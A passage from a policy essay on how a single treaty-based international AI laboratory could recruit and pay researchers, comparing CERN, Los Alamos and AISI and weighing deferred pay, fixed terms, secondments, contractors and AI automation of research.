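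Physicists also knew what their field paid when they chose it. Today's AI researchers are used to company salaries, and some have taken out mortgages based on them. If there were only one AI laboratory, it might eventually have a workforce like CERN's, because people who wanted higher pay would go into other fields from the start, but that could take a generation.

CERN also pays only a small part of the workforce that uses its machines. Most physicists on its experiments are visitors, although Juijn and colleagues write that it employs some 70% of the world's leading particle physicists. Universities and institutes elsewhere pay the salaries of these visitors, who number more than 12,000. CERN can use so many visitors because it publishes its science. A laboratory that had to guard its models could invite outsiders only for the research it was willing to share.

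### Would safety-minded researchers come?

There is a good case that many people would join. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought competition forced every company to cut corners, and a sole laboratory would remove that competition. Publicly accountable governments would oversee it, which might satisfy people who object to a few executives deciding how fast to build dangerous technology. More than 1,200 company employees have signed a letter asking for international help to pace frontier AI, though that is much easier than changing jobs.

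The laboratory would also have the best computers. Juijn and colleagues argue that academics moved to companies largely to test their ideas at a larger scale, and that a public laboratory could attract them in the same way. MAGIC's main task would be to make models safe before making them more capable, so someone like Jan Leike would not have to compete with a product team for computing power.

A treaty would stop the companies from competing for researchers with their missions as well as their salaries. In the earlier example, three researchers each valued a public mission at £500,000 a year, but one valued Anthropic's at £400,000 and so would give up only £100,000 to leave. If Anthropic could no longer build frontier models, that researcher could pursue the same purpose only at the public laboratory. If all three could earn £400,000 in finance, they would all accept a public salary of £150,000,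 instead of only one of them.

A sceptic would first object that researchers who had worked for years in exchange for shares might regard the treaty as confiscation. It would be hard to appeal to the idealism of people who had just lost millions. Governments could compensate them, but generous compensation would also let more of them retire.

Some of the most safety-minded researchers also distrust governments. In 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its models. When the company refused, the Pentagon declared it a military supply-chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Hundreds of employees at other companies supported Anthropic in a related dispute with the Pentagon. They might be reluctant to build the world's only advanced AI for a laboratory that the same government helped control. Scher and colleagues accept that their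 treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, although they think the present race creates more.

People who agree that AI is dangerous also disagree about what such a laboratory should do. MAGIC would slowly build more capable systems once it had shown that the current ones were safe. Scher and colleagues want a long halt first. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, now campaigns for a ban. A researcher who would take a 50% pay cut to build superintelligence carefully might refuse any cut to enforce a ban on it, and the reverse is equally likely.

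Governments can change a laboratory's purpose after people have joined, as happened at the American AI Safety Institute in 2025. A treaty with many members would be harder to change than one department's priorities. But if the treaty did change, staff who disliked the new purpose could not move to another frontier laboratory, because there would be no others.

The case that a mission could staff a laboratory is stronger for a few hundred people than for several thousand. The open letter, the resignations and AISI's own recruits suggest that a committed core exists, but they are weak evidence that the thousandth recruit would join for the same reasons. A sole laboratory would probably fill the remaining posts mainly because it offered good jobs when few comparable ones were left.

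### Ways to close the gap

The most direct way for a laboratory to compete with private rivals for staff is to link salaries to the market. METR already does this with base salaries but cannot match the shares that companies offer. A much richer public body could instead offer deferred cash, paid out over four years on the same schedule as shares. It should tie the money to length of service, since bonuses for more capable models would recreate the pressure to race.

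After a treaty, there would be no frontier companies whose pay the laboratory could use for comparison. If it matched each recruit's previous pay, as Los Alamos did, it would be paying £1 million to people who could now earn at most £400,000 elsewhere. Linking pay to salaries in finance and narrow AI would be cheaper, but it would disappoint recruits who used to earn more.

Fixed terms make a low salary easier to accept, for the same reason that tours of duty help AISI. The five- to seven-year programmes in *Building CERN for AI* would also give a team time to finish something substantial. But MAGIC's ban on similar work after leaving would undo much of the benefit, because researchers could not return to their specialism. The laboratory could pay people during the ban. For someone who worked five years at £300,000 a year and then received two years' full pay, this would add £120,000, or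 40%, to the cost of each working year.

Secondments avoid the pay gap if the home employer keeps paying the researcher. Petropoulos and colleagues propose letting companies lend staff to particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property. Researchers could keep their salary and shares, but they would also have a reason to protect the company's interests. The arrangement suits a public laboratory that works alongside private ones, but under a treaty only universities and narrow AI companies would have staff to lend.

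Temporary staff are useful only if they can start quickly. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that the American government has too few AI security specialists and no fast way to hire and clear outside experts for short periods in a crisis. Hiring typically takes months. A new laboratory could clear people before it needed them, though some of the people it vetted would never work there.

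Contractors could supply the most people, as they did for Apollo. A government could pay Anthropic or Google to run a laboratory on its behalf, with staff on company salaries. The government would then need the mission's appeal only to recruit the officials who supervised the work, who would earn far less than the people they were meant to control.

A treaty could also let the international laboratory take over an existing team. Robert Wilson's Princeton team joined Los Alamos as a group, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together in 2023. Researchers who value their colleagues may accept a change of employer more readily than a new job among strangers. Hiring whole teams would probably fill a large laboratory faster than recruiting one person at a time, but it would also bring in the habits and loyalties of a company whose conduct the treaty was meant to change.

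I would combine these methods rather than pay everyone alike.

### If AI does more of the research

The laboratory would need fewer people if AI did more of the work, and its pay bill would fall faster than its headcount. In the hypothetical field of 2,000 researchers, hiring 1,000 costs £850 million a year. If AI did 60% of the work and the laboratory needed 400 people, it could pay them about £640,000 each, for a total of about £250 million. If it needed 100, it could pay them £330,000 each, for a total of £33 million.

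Private laboratories would need fewer people too, and the effect on pay is hard to predict. Companies might dismiss many researchers, who would then be more willing to accept a public salary. But the few who remained would each direct a vast amount of computing, so companies might pay them far more. If outside pay for those 100 people rose to £5 million each, the same pay gap would mean public salaries of about £1.6 million and a total bill of £164 million.

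Policy could also affect staffing. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that if automated AI research crosses a dangerous threshold, governments should encourage companies to move people and computing power towards new applications or safety research. That would slow the riskiest work but give researchers more well-paid alternatives to a public laboratory.

A laboratory founded for safety might not be free to automate its research. *A Narrow Path* includes the condition that AIs do not improve other AIs, and Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI can automate the field. Under rules like these, people would have to do work that a private company would give to its models, so the laboratory would need nearly all of its 1,000 researchers.
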